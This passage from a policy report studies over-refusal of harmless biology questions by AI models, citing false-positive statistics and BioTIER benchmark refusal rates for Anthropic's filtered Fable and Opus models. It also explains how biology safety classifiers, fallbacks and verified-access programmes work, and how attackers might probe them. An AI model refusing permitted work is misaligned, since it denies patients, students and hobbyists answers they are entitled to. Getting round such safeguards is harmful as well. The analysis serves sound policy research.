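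The effect of filters on amateurs' success would be harder to measure, because a filter that blocks some useful answers will probably reduce success by less than removing AI altogether. If a filter lowered the success rate from 62% to 55%, the trial would need about 800 people per group to detect the drop. A small trial that found no significant loss would therefore be poor evidence that the filter was harmless to amateurs.

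### Can benefit and harm be separated?

If AI teaches people cell culture, it teaches honest and dishonest people alike, and calling that skill a benefit does not make it less dangerous. A sceptic could therefore object that we are just relabelling the risk, and would be right as far as skill goes. Romero-Severson and colleagues call an AI's capability "value neutral" until someone acts on it. Testing a cell culture cannot show what its owner intends to do next.

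But the same skill can be much more useful to some people than to others. A student who learns cell culture gets much of what they took the class for. For an attacker, cell culture would be at most one stage in a long project, and useless if a later stage failed. The benefit and the risk of a 14-point gain therefore have to be calculated separately, each based on how many people are in that group and what they still need to do.

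Benefit and harm also depend on different kinds of performance. An attacker needs to finish the task and may not care about being able to repeat it without AI, but a learner often cares about that. Uplift trials normally measure what people can do with AI, which is the more relevant measure for misuse. Bastani and colleagues' trial shows that performance with AI can rise while learning falls. A good tutor could also help a patient attacker, since the trial's tutor version improved assisted performance even more than the ordinary chatbot did.

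The overlap is also much smaller for some tasks than for others. Helping a patient understand a paper or helping a volunteer recognise beetles benefits lay people considerably and has very little to do with weapons. The sceptic's objection is strongest for advanced laboratory work, where a benefit trial and a risk trial may have to use the same task. Researchers could then run one trial and report both what it implies about misuse and what honest learners gained.

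### What people do with the skill

A trial can show that AI helped someone learn to culture cells, but not what they will do with that ability. Researchers could contact both groups a year later and ask who had finished a project of their own, joined a community laboratory or taught someone else. People with successful projects would be more likely to reply, so the researchers would have to follow up with those who didn't. They could still learn a lot about legitimate use this way, but they would learn almost nothing about misuse, because an attacker would not report it and a trial of 400 people would almost certainly contain no attackers.

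Trial participants also work on a task chosen for them. In real life, AI may affect whether a person starts a project, as it seems to have done when ChatGPT suggested immunotherapy to Paul Conyngham for his dog. A chatbot could also put someone off a sensible project by making it sound hopelessly difficult. Active Site's participants received hourly pay and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. An unpaid hobbyist might give up after two failed attempts, so an AI that kept them interested could be more useful outside the trial than in it.

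A trial of this size can't measure rare successes either. If one amateur project in 5,000 led to an important discovery, a trial of 400 people would have only about an 8% chance of including one. Such a discovery might be worth more than all the completed class projects together, but the trial would most likely record its value as zero.

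## How AI companies filter biology questions

Anthropic's published account of its biology filter explains how the filter works and why the company made it so strict. It doesn't include a trial with three groups, which could show how much a filter sets amateurs back. Anthropic changed the filter on its Fable models several times in the second half of 2026, so these models are a good case for studying how a filter affects people with harmless questions.

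### What happens to a question

Anthropic starts with written rules, which it calls a constitution, that set out which biology content the filter should let through and which it should catch. The company prepares training examples based on these rules and trains the filter on them. New rules affect users only after Anthropic has retrained the filter and checked the result.

Anthropic places biology content on a spectrum from clearly harmless, through dual-use, to clearly harmful. Its filter is meant to catch everything from dual-use onwards. It also catches some requests just on the harmless side of that line, which Anthropic calls a safety margin and describes as "very likely benign". The filter makes mistakes near the line, and the margin presumably reduces how often those mistakes let something dangerous through, but it disadvantages people whose harmless questions resemble riskier ones.

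This report opened with a question about which features of viral surface proteins antibodies recognise. That question could well fall in the dual-use band, because virology is a restricted subject. The filter would then block it whether a teacher or an attacker had typed it. Anthropic would not count the teacher's blocked question as a false positive, because it uses that term for content outside the restricted areas. Someone who judges requests by intention would count it as one. A company could therefore have a false positive rate of zero by its own definition and still block every amateur who asks about viruses.

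According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filter checks the question and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and memory from earlier conversations. An amateur could trigger it with a document they had forgotten was attached.

In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked biology question goes to an older Opus model. The user sees a notice and an answer labelled with that model's name, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Programmers who connect their own software to Claude get no answer unless they have set up a fallback. They also pay for biology requests that the filter blocks before any answer appears. Anthropic says this rule is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June, reports that a flagged request never reached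 Fable 5. The filter can also stop an answer partway through.

### The launch in June

Anthropic's earlier filters covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When the company launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it did this because it was worried about well-resourced people seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the model behind Fable 5 outperformed specialised software at a step in designing the viruses that carry gene therapies. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design dangerous viruses.

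The company knew that the filter was too broad, and later wrote that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody. This defence has merit, because biology users would otherwise have had no access to Fable 5 in June, and they still got answers from Opus 4.8, the model they would have been using anyway. The defence gets weaker the longer the broad filter stays in place.

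At launch, Anthropic also reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions across all users and subjects. If 3% of sessions concerned biology or chemistry, the company could have blocked every one of them and still reported a number below 5%.

Users had only three days with the model at first. On June 12, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government imposed export controls on them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the models were back by July 1.

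### The complaints

*Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) is a first-hand account of the June filter. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that uses RNA data to estimate how active genes are. He wanted to rewrite it in another programming language, and gave Fable 5 a detailed description of the job with instructions for testing. The filter flagged the request immediately, and Claude offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Translating a program is a software task, but any detailed description of salmon would include a lot of biology.

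Patro did not lose much, since he had already used Opus models for similar rewrites, mostly without trouble, and he eventually produced the new version. But his case was close to the best one, because he was a professional with a working alternative. A beginner might think the notice meant they had asked something dangerous.

The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes the over-blocking as a running joke. One observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users' sessions stopped mid-task.

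*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, measured how often Fable 5's filter flagged harmless questions. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam for AI models, 15 from each of eight subjects. The test is undated, but its results are consistent with the filter used at launch.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
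| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The overall block rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, because half the questions came from subjects where the filter blocked nothing. In the four subjects related to biology and chemistry, it blocked 43 of 60 questions, or 72%. The sample of 15 questions per subject is also very small. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, but if they were a random sample, the true block rate could plausibly be as low as about 82%. Still, it is odd that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology.

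### August to December

In early August Anthropic loosened the filter. It had rewritten the rules to set out exemptions for harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the filter on new examples. Anthropic said people should see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about laboratory results, symptoms or biology they were studying. In its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

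Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. Requests in these areas now fell back to Opus 5, a newer and better model than the one that had answered them in June. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. This excludes work like Anthropic's own example, the development of the blood pressure medicine captopril, which scientists created by studying toxic components of snake venom.

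The revision probably helped amateurs most with reading and learning. A patient trying to understand a test result gained a lot from it, as did a student in an evening class. It did much less for someone like Paul Conyngham, who wanted a vaccine designed for his dog's tumour, or for a Foldit player who wants help with a new protein.

The restrictions have changed little in outline since then. Fable 5.1 came out in September, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that questions about life sciences research and development still go to Opus models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, states that this model also has the expanded biology safeguards of Fable 5 and 5.1. People who had used Opus partly to avoid Fable's strict filter met a similar one when they upgraded.

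Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, again with what *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls strong biology safeguards. The model's help page still warns that a "large fraction" of dual-use biology questions will fall back to Opus 5 and advises against using Fable for professional biology, which Anthropic leaves to its verified access programme.

### What the 85% figure measures

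Anthropic has described the August improvement in two ways. In August it wrote that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. In September it wrote that the filter fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August description seems to cover every biology question that triggers a fallback, while the September one leaves out advanced questions, where amateurs with a serious project are most likely to have trouble.

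Total fallbacks could drop by 85% even if fallbacks on virology, toxicology and molecular design did not drop at all. Suppose the old filter produced 1,000 fallbacks, 900 on everyday questions and 100 on those three subjects. If the new filter cut the first group to 50 and left the second at 100, the total would fall by 85% to 150, but a community laboratory member who asks about viruses would notice no difference.

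The share of harmless questions still blocked also depends on how many the filter blocked at launch. If it blocked 90% of harmless elementary questions, an 85% cut would leave 13.5% blocked, and if it blocked 40%, the cut would leave 6%. The anonymous exam test suggests a starting rate near the top of that range for school biology, which would leave about one question in seven blocked, although exam questions may not resemble what people normally ask. By September Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, but it gave no figure there either.

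Anthropic says it verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 99% of the time or 90%, so the statement doesn't show what share of harmful requests gets through. The fall in fallbacks is good evidence that many users had a better experience in August than in July, but it is not by itself evidence of a more accurate filter, because switching the filter off would eliminate fallbacks entirely.

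### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate filter will mostly catch honest people, because there are so many more of them. Suppose that people send 1,000,000 requests, 10 of them malicious. The filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. These figures are assumptions, since no company has published the real ones for biology. The results are:

- Malicious requests stopped: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, so 9 or 10
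- Harmless requests blocked: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

The filter blocks more than 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious one. In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are malicious, *s* the share of these that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocks, the malicious share of everything blocked is

*bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

With the numbers above, this comes to about 0.1%. Cutting *f* by 85%, from 1% to 0.15%, would reduce the number of harmless requests blocked to about 1,500, still nearly 160 for each malicious request stopped. For the filter to block equal numbers of harmless and malicious requests, it would have to block only about one harmless request in 100,000.

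So a blocked request is almost no evidence that the sender means harm, and a company that closed accounts after a single block would punish honest people almost every time. The filter in the example still stops nearly all the malicious requests. Whether that justifies 10,000 interruptions depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

The 1% is also an average, and mistaken blocks will not be spread evenly. If all 10,000 fell on the 20,000 requests about microbes, half of those requests would fail and users with other interests would notice nothing. Frequent users are more likely to be blocked at some point. At a 1% error rate, someone who asks 200 harmless questions has an 87% chance of at least one block. Malicious users face repeated filtering too. A long project takes many answers, so a filter that misses 5% of malicious requests does not give 5% of malicious people everything they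 need.

### Tests of what models refuse

Companies can't use ordinary traffic to measure what share of harmful requests their filters catch, because the requests they miss aren't labeled. Researchers therefore write test questions and agree beforehand on how a model should handle each one. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from SecureBio, contains 542 such questions written by 15 experts with doctorates. A model open to the general public should refuse 398 of them, of which 249 concern potentially catastrophic misuse and 149 concern dual-use research that the team thinks verified scientists should be able to discuss. It should answer the other 144, many of which are deliberately close to the boundary, such as general questions about virology or biosafety.

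The team put each question to 52 models from ten developers, ten times per model. Unless the company's system blocked the request outright, three other AI models judged by majority vote whether the response contained what the question had asked for. An answer still counted if it was full of warnings. The judges did not check whether answers were correct, so the test shows which questions a model will answer but not how much its answers would help anyone.

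The team tested most of the models in the spring of 2026 and repeated the test on four leading ones on July 2. The last column shows the results of the first run.

| Model | Hazardous questions refused, first run | Hazardous questions refused, July | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 95% | 95% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 80% | 68% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 67% | 52% | 98% or more |
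| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 46% | 74% | 98% or more |
| GPT-oss 120B (OpenAI, open-weight) | 47% | not repeated | 98% or more |

The 52 models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous questions, and most answered more than 98% of the harmless ones. Over-refusal was largely a problem with Anthropic's strictest models, which answered between 76% and 89% of the harmless questions. For the two worst of these, Marshall and colleagues found that the wrongly refused questions were concentrated near the boundary between harmless and hazardous. But only Anthropic's models refused more than about 80% of the hazardous questions. In this test, no developer had a model that refused nearly all the hazardous questions without also refusing at least a tenth of the harmless ones.

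The trade-off appears much smaller for systems further down the table. Google raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate by 28 percentage points between the two runs, apparently by adding a filter around the model, and its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. A company with a lax system can probably make it considerably safer without making it much less useful to amateurs.

The companies' stated policies only partly explain these differences. Marshall and colleagues note that OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having high capability in biology and chemistry, which calls for extra protection. Google judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached the level at which its framework requires the strongest measures, but added precautions anyway. Yet by July, Google's model was refusing more of the hazardous questions than OpenAI's was.

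SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless questions on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. These results are more informative than the 85% figure because they cover both kinds of error. They suggest that Anthropic made the filter better at telling harmless questions from hazardous ones instead of just weakening it, though the hazardous questions may be too clear-cut to reveal a small loss of protection.

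The November result is still strict. Compared with Opus 4.8 in July, Opus 5.5 refused about 16 more of the 398 hazardous questions and over 40 more of the 144 harmless ones. Anthropic may think this trade-off is worthwhile, because Opus 5.5 is also more capable and each hazardous answer it gave could do more damage. The 57% is not an estimate of the share of ordinary biology questions that get through, since the test set leans towards questions near the boundary between harmless and hazardous. The test also counts a block as a refusal even where someone using Anthropic's apps might get an answer from an older model.

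Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests", but this finding does not come from tests of biology questions. A biology student who relied on it would get the wrong impression of how often the model refuses such questions. The over-refusal rates in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 do not come from tests of biology questions either.

### One question that Opus 5.5 declined

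*Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026) compared Opus 5.5, two days after its release, with Opus 5 and four open-weight models. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked for a research summary on why one step in preparing samples for clinical metagenomics works. In clinical metagenomics, scientists look for microbes by sequencing the genetic material in a patient's sample. Opus 5.5 declined the question on biosecurity grounds. The other five models answered, and Quick graded the results.

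Opus 5 scored 75%. The open-weight models gave seven answers, because three of them ran at two levels of effort, and the answers scored from 60% to 85%. One of the two best answers cost five cents, while the refusal cost two cents.

The comparison consists of only one question and nine runs. The single grader had written the question himself, and Constantinides and Quick do not mention hiding the models' names from him. DeepSeek's model scored 60% at one setting and 85% at the other, so the gap between Opus 5 and the best open-weight answers may mean nothing. The test does show that Anthropic's filter can block a legitimate medical question that freely available models answer well, but not how often this happens. SecureBio's result for October suggests that this was not an isolated case, at least for questions near the boundary.

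Constantinides and Quick also complain that the blocking is erratic. They recall Opus refusing a question about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Erratic blocking may be worse for beginners than a strict but predictable rule, because they can't learn from it which questions are acceptable.

### What good alternatives do to a filter

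In the metagenomics example, the block barely inconvenienced anyone who knew that Opus 5 or the open-weight models would answer, and it would have hindered an attacker no more than that. A filter both burdens honest people more and protects the public more when the restricted model is far ahead of the alternatives.

Someone planning serious harm has a strong reason to look for another model when a filter blocks them. A patient with one subscription and little time may accept a worse answer or give up, and may never have heard of open-weight models. If so, as good alternatives spread, a filter's protection shrinks faster than its burden on honest users does.

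This is a reason to keep filters narrow and aim them at questions on which the restricted model gives much better help than anything people can download. A company could check each blocked topic by putting questions about it to the best open-weight models every few months and having experts grade the answers. Experts are needed because a model that doesn't refuse may still be wrong, and bad advice sets an attacker back just as it did the beginners who ordered the wrong cloning materials in the Active Site trial. If the open-weight answers were just as good, blocking the topic would do little to prevent misuse.

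If every company drops a restriction because another company's model already answers the question, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Marshall and colleagues would prefer that all developers adopt a shared minimum set of restrictions for the most dangerous topics. Open-weight models are far from meeting such a minimum, since the best of them in the BioTIER test refused less than half of the hazardous questions. They are also harder to correct. Anthropic seems to have retuned Opus 5.5's filter within a week, but no developer can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

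## Verified access and people without an institution

When a filter blocks a harmless question, the user can try another model or ask the company to loosen the filter for them. Verified access programmes handle requests to loosen the filter, and in return the company learns who the user is, what they are working on and whom to call if something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for biology, designed mainly for organisations.

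### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application form and contract for its general-purpose models, describes the process in the most detail. One person applies on behalf of an organisation and must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to do so. They also describe the biology they want to do, which must fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents before it decides and throughout the access period.

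Approval covers only the activities described in the application. The uses OpenAI may approve include biomedical research, public health work, biological data analysis, biosafety and "institutionally supervised scientific education". The last matters most to amateurs because it is the only one that plainly describes beginners.

The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, and must correct anything in its application that stops being true. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. If someone breaks the terms and a third party is harmed, the organisation must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this.

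Verified users still face some restrictions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* serves select institutions with existing service agreements. Under the program, the models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block help with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

Asking about affiliation is sensible because an employer can confirm that a person exists, a colleague may notice odd behaviour, and an organisation has assets and a reputation to lose. But affiliation is weak evidence about intentions, as the anthrax letters show.

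OpenAI writes that its checks help it tell "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from "actors without a legitimate scientific need". A retired teacher who studies pond life at home fits neither description, because they have a legitimate interest but nobody oversees their work. OpenAI's form has no option for people in this position.

### What OpenAI asks of an organisation

The hardest condition for a small group to meet concerns insiders, meaning people who already have access and might misuse it. To tick the form's statement on this, an organisation must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as regular access reviews and background checks "where appropriate", and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. OpenAI asks applicants to tick the statements that apply to them, but doesn't say on the form whether an organisation can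 get in without ticking this one.

OpenAI also has a family of models for life scientists, GPT-Rosalind, with its own conditions. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, Research and Discovery. Research is for work at the frontier. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments, and is monitored more strictly. Discovery covers much of what an amateur wants from a chatbot, but it is also closed to individuals. An organisation needs an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI, while a laboratory at an American university can apply through its lead scientist.

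In the summer of 2026, while GPT-Rosalind was in preview, OpenAI's *Request access* also listed a "clear public benefit" among the conditions, along with a government ID check and basic business information. A hobby can have a public benefit, but most people take one up for their own sake. Much university research is also done for the researchers' own sake, but they have learned to describe it in terms of public benefit on forms.

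Even professionals can have trouble getting help. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist in Taiwan whose university has no institutional account complains that they can't get answers to virology questions on a personal one. Another thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, begins with a user who gets blocked while debugging code and summarising results, and who thinks trusted access is open only to Americans or is hard for individuals to get.

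Two complaints are too few to show how common the problem is, and these users may have misread some of the rules. OpenAI's form for its general-purpose models doesn't mention being limited to the United States, and an organisation without an OpenAI account can still apply. But an employee needs authority to sign for the whole university, and a university lawyer may be slow to accept liabilities that appear unlimited just to give one virologist access to a chatbot.

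### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it announced the Life Sciences Verification Program for "life sciences professionals". The programme's safeguards allow professional research and development, but the model's other restrictions still apply. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to open the programme to more scientists. At the time, only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so no community laboratory in Britain, Germany or Canada had access.

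Anthropic has since opened applications. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current model is available to "vetted organizations", and life sciences researchers can apply through the programme. The September announcement also included vetted individuals. The newer wording may be a change of policy or just looser drafting, but it makes it less clear whether a lone applicant is eligible.

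Anthropic gives much less detail about its programme than OpenAI gives about its own. The Mythos 5.2 page doesn't specify which kinds of organisation qualify, what proof they need, or whether there are grades of access. Anthropic's similar programme for computer security does have named levels, Defense Access and Red Team Access, and Anthropic tells applicants how to link their accounts and who in an organisation assigns access.

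Money would probably not be the main obstacle. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens. If each of 12 people in an evening class used 100,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens over a course, the total bill would be about $34.

Privacy could be a bigger problem. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default so that it can monitor them for misuse. It is building an alternative for enterprise customers that keeps the data in their own cloud storage. A community laboratory probably won't have the privacy that this will give a drug company.

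Anthropic's cheaper offers for scientists don't solve the access problem either. The *Claude Team plan for scientists* is open to academic and nonprofit research institutions around the world, with a minimum of one seat. Registration requires a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a laboratory) or someone equivalent. Any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists on these schemes still have to use Opus models, and the credits don't change which questions those models will answer.

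### Three applicants

The published conditions give quite different results for a non-profit community laboratory, a secondary-school iGEM team and a hobbyist working alone.

| Applicant | OpenAI's general-purpose models | GPT-Rosalind | Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community laboratory | Can apply, but may fail on insider controls | Can apply with a business agreement; members' status unclear | Is an organisation, but not clearly a professional one |
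| School iGEM team | School can apply for supervised education | Not covered by the university plan; school would need a business agreement | Unclear, and students are not professionals |
| Hobbyist alone | Cannot meet the affiliation rule | Cannot apply as an individual | No stated route |

The community laboratory is the most debatable case. It is an organisation with an address, a mission and usually someone in charge of safety, who could serve as the named overseer. Its classes resemble supervised scientific education. Background checks on members would be unusual, but OpenAI asks for them only where appropriate. The 24-hour rule would be harder to meet for an organiser with a day job, although an email is enough and the laboratory would have a strong reason to send one.

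Members' own projects are the hardest part of giving a community laboratory access. OpenAI approves "institutionally authorized" research, and a laboratory that lets a member use the microscope has not necessarily authorised a research project. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI limits access to internal work by authorised personnel and forbids organisations to pass it on to outside users through a service. A volunteer who teaches the Tuesday class could reasonably count as personnel. A member who pays monthly dues and works on their own idea could be personnel or a customer, and OpenAI doesn't define the term on its help page. If such members are customers, a community laboratory's approval would benefit only the people who run it.

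The laboratory also has to consider the liability clause. A university can pay a legal bill that would close a community laboratory, so if its board is cautious, the laboratory might turn down access that OpenAI was willing to grant.

A school is better placed to apply than one might expect, because it has a mission to educate, staff who supervise, and established ways to report misconduct. A head teacher could authorise the team's project and apply on the team's behalf. OpenAI's form sets no minimum age for the people who will use the access. Anthropic requires individual applicants for its science credits to be at least 18, which excludes most of the students but not their teacher.

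But the school may have little need for wider access. Because iGEM limits high-school teams to its White List, the team should not be asking about dangerous organisms and would mostly want the public model to stop blocking ordinary questions. It may seem odd to ask a biology teacher to monitor insider threats so that students can ask about harmless bacteria.

Under OpenAI's terms, hobbyists can't apply without a verifiable organisation, however strong their record or harmless their project. Having a doctorate or offering to show a passport would not help. Anthropic's September mention of individuals left a slight possibility of access for independent professionals, but someone who does biology for pleasure is not a professional in the usual sense. Hobbyists can still use the public models, and may need nothing more. Those who do must join an organisation or persuade one to support them.

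### How DNA sellers treat customers without an institution

Companies that make DNA to order faced a similar problem years before chatbot developers did. They sell a useful product to thousands of strangers, a few of whom could misuse it. The US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance for these companies in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and Britain published its own in 2024.

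Under the American guidance, a DNA seller checks both the customer and the order. If either raises a concern, the seller asks more questions, including what the customer plans to do with the DNA. In the 2010 version, the government told sellers to record a customer's institutional or corporate affiliation if there was one. An affiliation is therefore evidence of a legitimate purpose, but a customer without one can still be legitimate. The government let each seller decide what other evidence to accept.

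In 2024 the White House made federal research funding conditional on buying synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. Neither measure created a licence for private individuals.

Sellers can be much stricter than the guidance requires, as the British amateurs found when they had to order through a community laboratory. This is partly because checking an unfamiliar customer takes about as long for a small order as for a large one, and universities order regularly. An AI company has the same incentive. If a manual check costs $100 and a hobbyist pays $20 a month, the check uses up five months of revenue from that customer.

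This precedent is useful because the seller waits to ask for an explanation until something about the purchase or the customer raises a concern. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for affiliation with an organisation at the start, then relax restrictions on a wide range of subjects at once. They could instead let individuals prove their identity and purpose to get access to a narrow subject, and require an institution only for the most dangerous subjects.

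Identity checks on individuals would do less for an AI company than they do for a DNA seller, unless the company also looked at how each conversation developed. A DNA seller needs a delivery address and can examine the whole order before shipping it. An AI company receives questions one at a time, and their purpose may become clear only near the end of the conversation.

### A community laboratory as sponsor

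The British amateurs who ordered through their laboratory were using it as a sponsor. An AI company could formalise this by letting a recognised laboratory vouch for named members. OpenAI and Anthropic already have a similar arrangement for universities, where a lead scientist applies and then adds people from the laboratory.

A sponsor would know things about a member that no identity check can reveal, such as whether they label their samples and what they say they are trying to do. The sponsor could also end a member's access quickly. Hobbyists who work alone would at least have a reason to visit a nearby laboratory, if there is one, instead of simply being refused.

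The work would fall mostly on volunteers, who are often overburdened already. Suppose a laboratory sponsors 60 members and spends an hour on each at the start, then 15 minutes reviewing each one every three months. That comes to 120 hours in the first year, or three working weeks. The company could pay for the time, and it would have to limit the laboratory's liability, because few non-profits could accept OpenAI's current liability clause for dozens of people.

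Sponsorship also lets the organisers see members' private conversations. A member might ask a chatbot about their own cancer and not want the laboratory's treasurer to read the exchange. The organisers could confirm who the members are without seeing what they ask, and leave monitoring to the company. They would then know less about misuse, but they don't know what members read at home now either.

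A patient attacker could join a laboratory, behave well for six months and get the same access as everyone else. Supervisors can watch members at the bench, but not when they use the chatbot at home. This is a good reason to exclude the most dangerous subjects from any access that a laboratory sponsors, but a weaker reason to deny members help with ordinary laboratory work, which an attacker could also learn in the laboratory's classes.

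### Approving a project instead of a person

AI companies already have parts of a project review like iGEM's. OpenAI limits its biology customers to the activities in their approved applications. Anthropic asks people applying for its science credits to give details of their team and project, and it screens proposals for biosecurity, though it expects applicants to come from academia or a non-profit. Neither company has combined these parts into a way for people without an institution to get access.

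A hobbyist could submit a page describing the organism, the place of work and the aim, and get less restricted answers on that subject for six months. If 5,000 amateurs each submitted one project a year and each review took two hours, the company would need about five full-time reviewers. A company that sells models to large parts of the economy could afford this, and it could charge a small fee. It would need many more reviewers if people outside the organised movement also applied, so it would probably have to start with a fixed quota.

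Applicants would give up some privacy, because a project description can reveal an unpatented invention or a relative's genetic disease. iGEM publishes its teams' forms, which suits a competition, but an AI company would need to promise to keep proposals private and delete them after a set time.

Applicants can lie about their projects, so approval would have to restrict the answers to the stated subject, and the company would have to notice when questions moved away from it. But honest users' projects also change. Someone who starts with yeast in bread may become interested in the bacteria in sourdough, and a system that treated every change of plan as suspicious would be tiresome to use. Letting people amend a project with a short note would help, but it would require more review.

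### Wider answers for supervised teaching

OpenAI's approval of supervised education is the simplest starting point. A teacher could submit a course outline, and the company could then give the class a shared workspace where the model would answer a wider range of questions until the course ended. Community laboratories, schools and public libraries could use this, and the company would check one teacher instead of 12 students.

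A teaching workspace would be useful even if it excluded dual-use research and only added reliable answers to the harmless questions that Claude Opus 5.5 refused in SecureBio's test.

The teacher would have to prepare the application, manage the accounts, and plan for students who join late. Schools would also need to know how long the company keeps children's conversations and who can read them. Anthropic's 30-day default may be acceptable for adults who have read the terms, but a parent could reasonably want to be asked before it applies to their child.

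However, if a question is suitable for a beginners' class, the public model ought to answer it for someone who can't afford the class. A special route for teachers could also reduce the pressure on a company to fix its filter, because teachers are among the people most likely to complain. Such a route makes sense as a temporary measure while filters are crude, or for advanced courses that touch on restricted subjects.

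### Appeals

A GPT-Rosalind applicant who receives an unfavourable decision can follow the instructions in the decision notice or contact support. OpenAI warns that a new application may not succeed either, and it does not promise a second reviewer or a deadline. Someone blocked by the filter on an ordinary account has even less recourse, because there is no application to reconsider.

A basic appeals process would let users ask a person to review a blocked question. In the earlier example, 10,000 of a million requests were wrongly blocked. If users appealed one in a hundred of those, and each appeal took ten minutes, reviewers would spend about 17 hours. A company with a billion requests would need about eight full-time staff. Biologists who can judge such cases are expensive, but the department would be small.

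A human reviewer would see the conversation, including any medical details in it, so users should choose whether to appeal and see exactly what they are sending. A more serious problem is that detailed explanations would help an attacker work out what the filter blocks. Reviewers could avoid this by telling the user only that the appeal was accepted and correcting the filter for everyone at the next update. This would do little for someone in the middle of an experiment, who would have to wait for the update.

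Appeals also favour people who are sure they were right. A professional such as Rob Patro would appeal, while a beginner might assume the filter was right. The number of appeals would therefore be a poor measure of how many amateurs a filter wrongly blocked.

### Refusal figures by user group

Companies could publish how often they refuse harmless questions from different groups, such as patients, students, community lab members and professional scientists. SecureBio already publishes each model's refusal rates for harmless and hazardous questions, but does not break them down by type of user.

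Counting real users by group would reduce their privacy, because the company would have to know who is a patient and who is a hobbyist. Many people would rather be blocked now and then than tell a chatbot company about their illness. The company would also have to decide which blocked questions were harmless, even though it has an obvious interest in the answer.

A set of test questions from each group would avoid most of this. Patient organisations, teachers and community laboratories could write questions their members actually ask, and biosecurity experts could remove any that the public model should refuse. With 400 questions in a set, the margin of error on the block rate would be about five percentage points at most. Writing and checking the questions might take a few weeks of expert time. The company would learn nothing about individual users.

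A company could still tune its filter to the test, or weaken the filter to improve its published score. An outside organisation would therefore have to keep the questions private until each round ended, replace them regularly, and publish the score in the same table as the share of hazardous questions refused.

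## Weighing lay benefit against the risk of misuse

Figures on wrongly blocked questions would show how often amateurs lose an answer, but a company would still have to judge whether the protection is worth the loss. A simple rule makes clear what that judgement depends on. The company takes one class of request, such as questions about virology, and restricts it if

*q* × *r* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *b*

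Here *q* is the share of requests in the class made with harmful intent, *r* is the added chance of a catastrophe for each such request the model answers, *H* is the size of the harm, and *b* is the average benefit lost when the company restricts a legitimate request. The left side is the expected harm from answering one request, and the right side is the expected loss from restricting it.

Both *r* and *b* depend on what the person could get anyway, including an answer from the fallback model. In the metagenomics example from Constantinides and Quick, both were close to zero for anyone who knew that open-weight models would answer.

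### How much depends on unmeasured numbers

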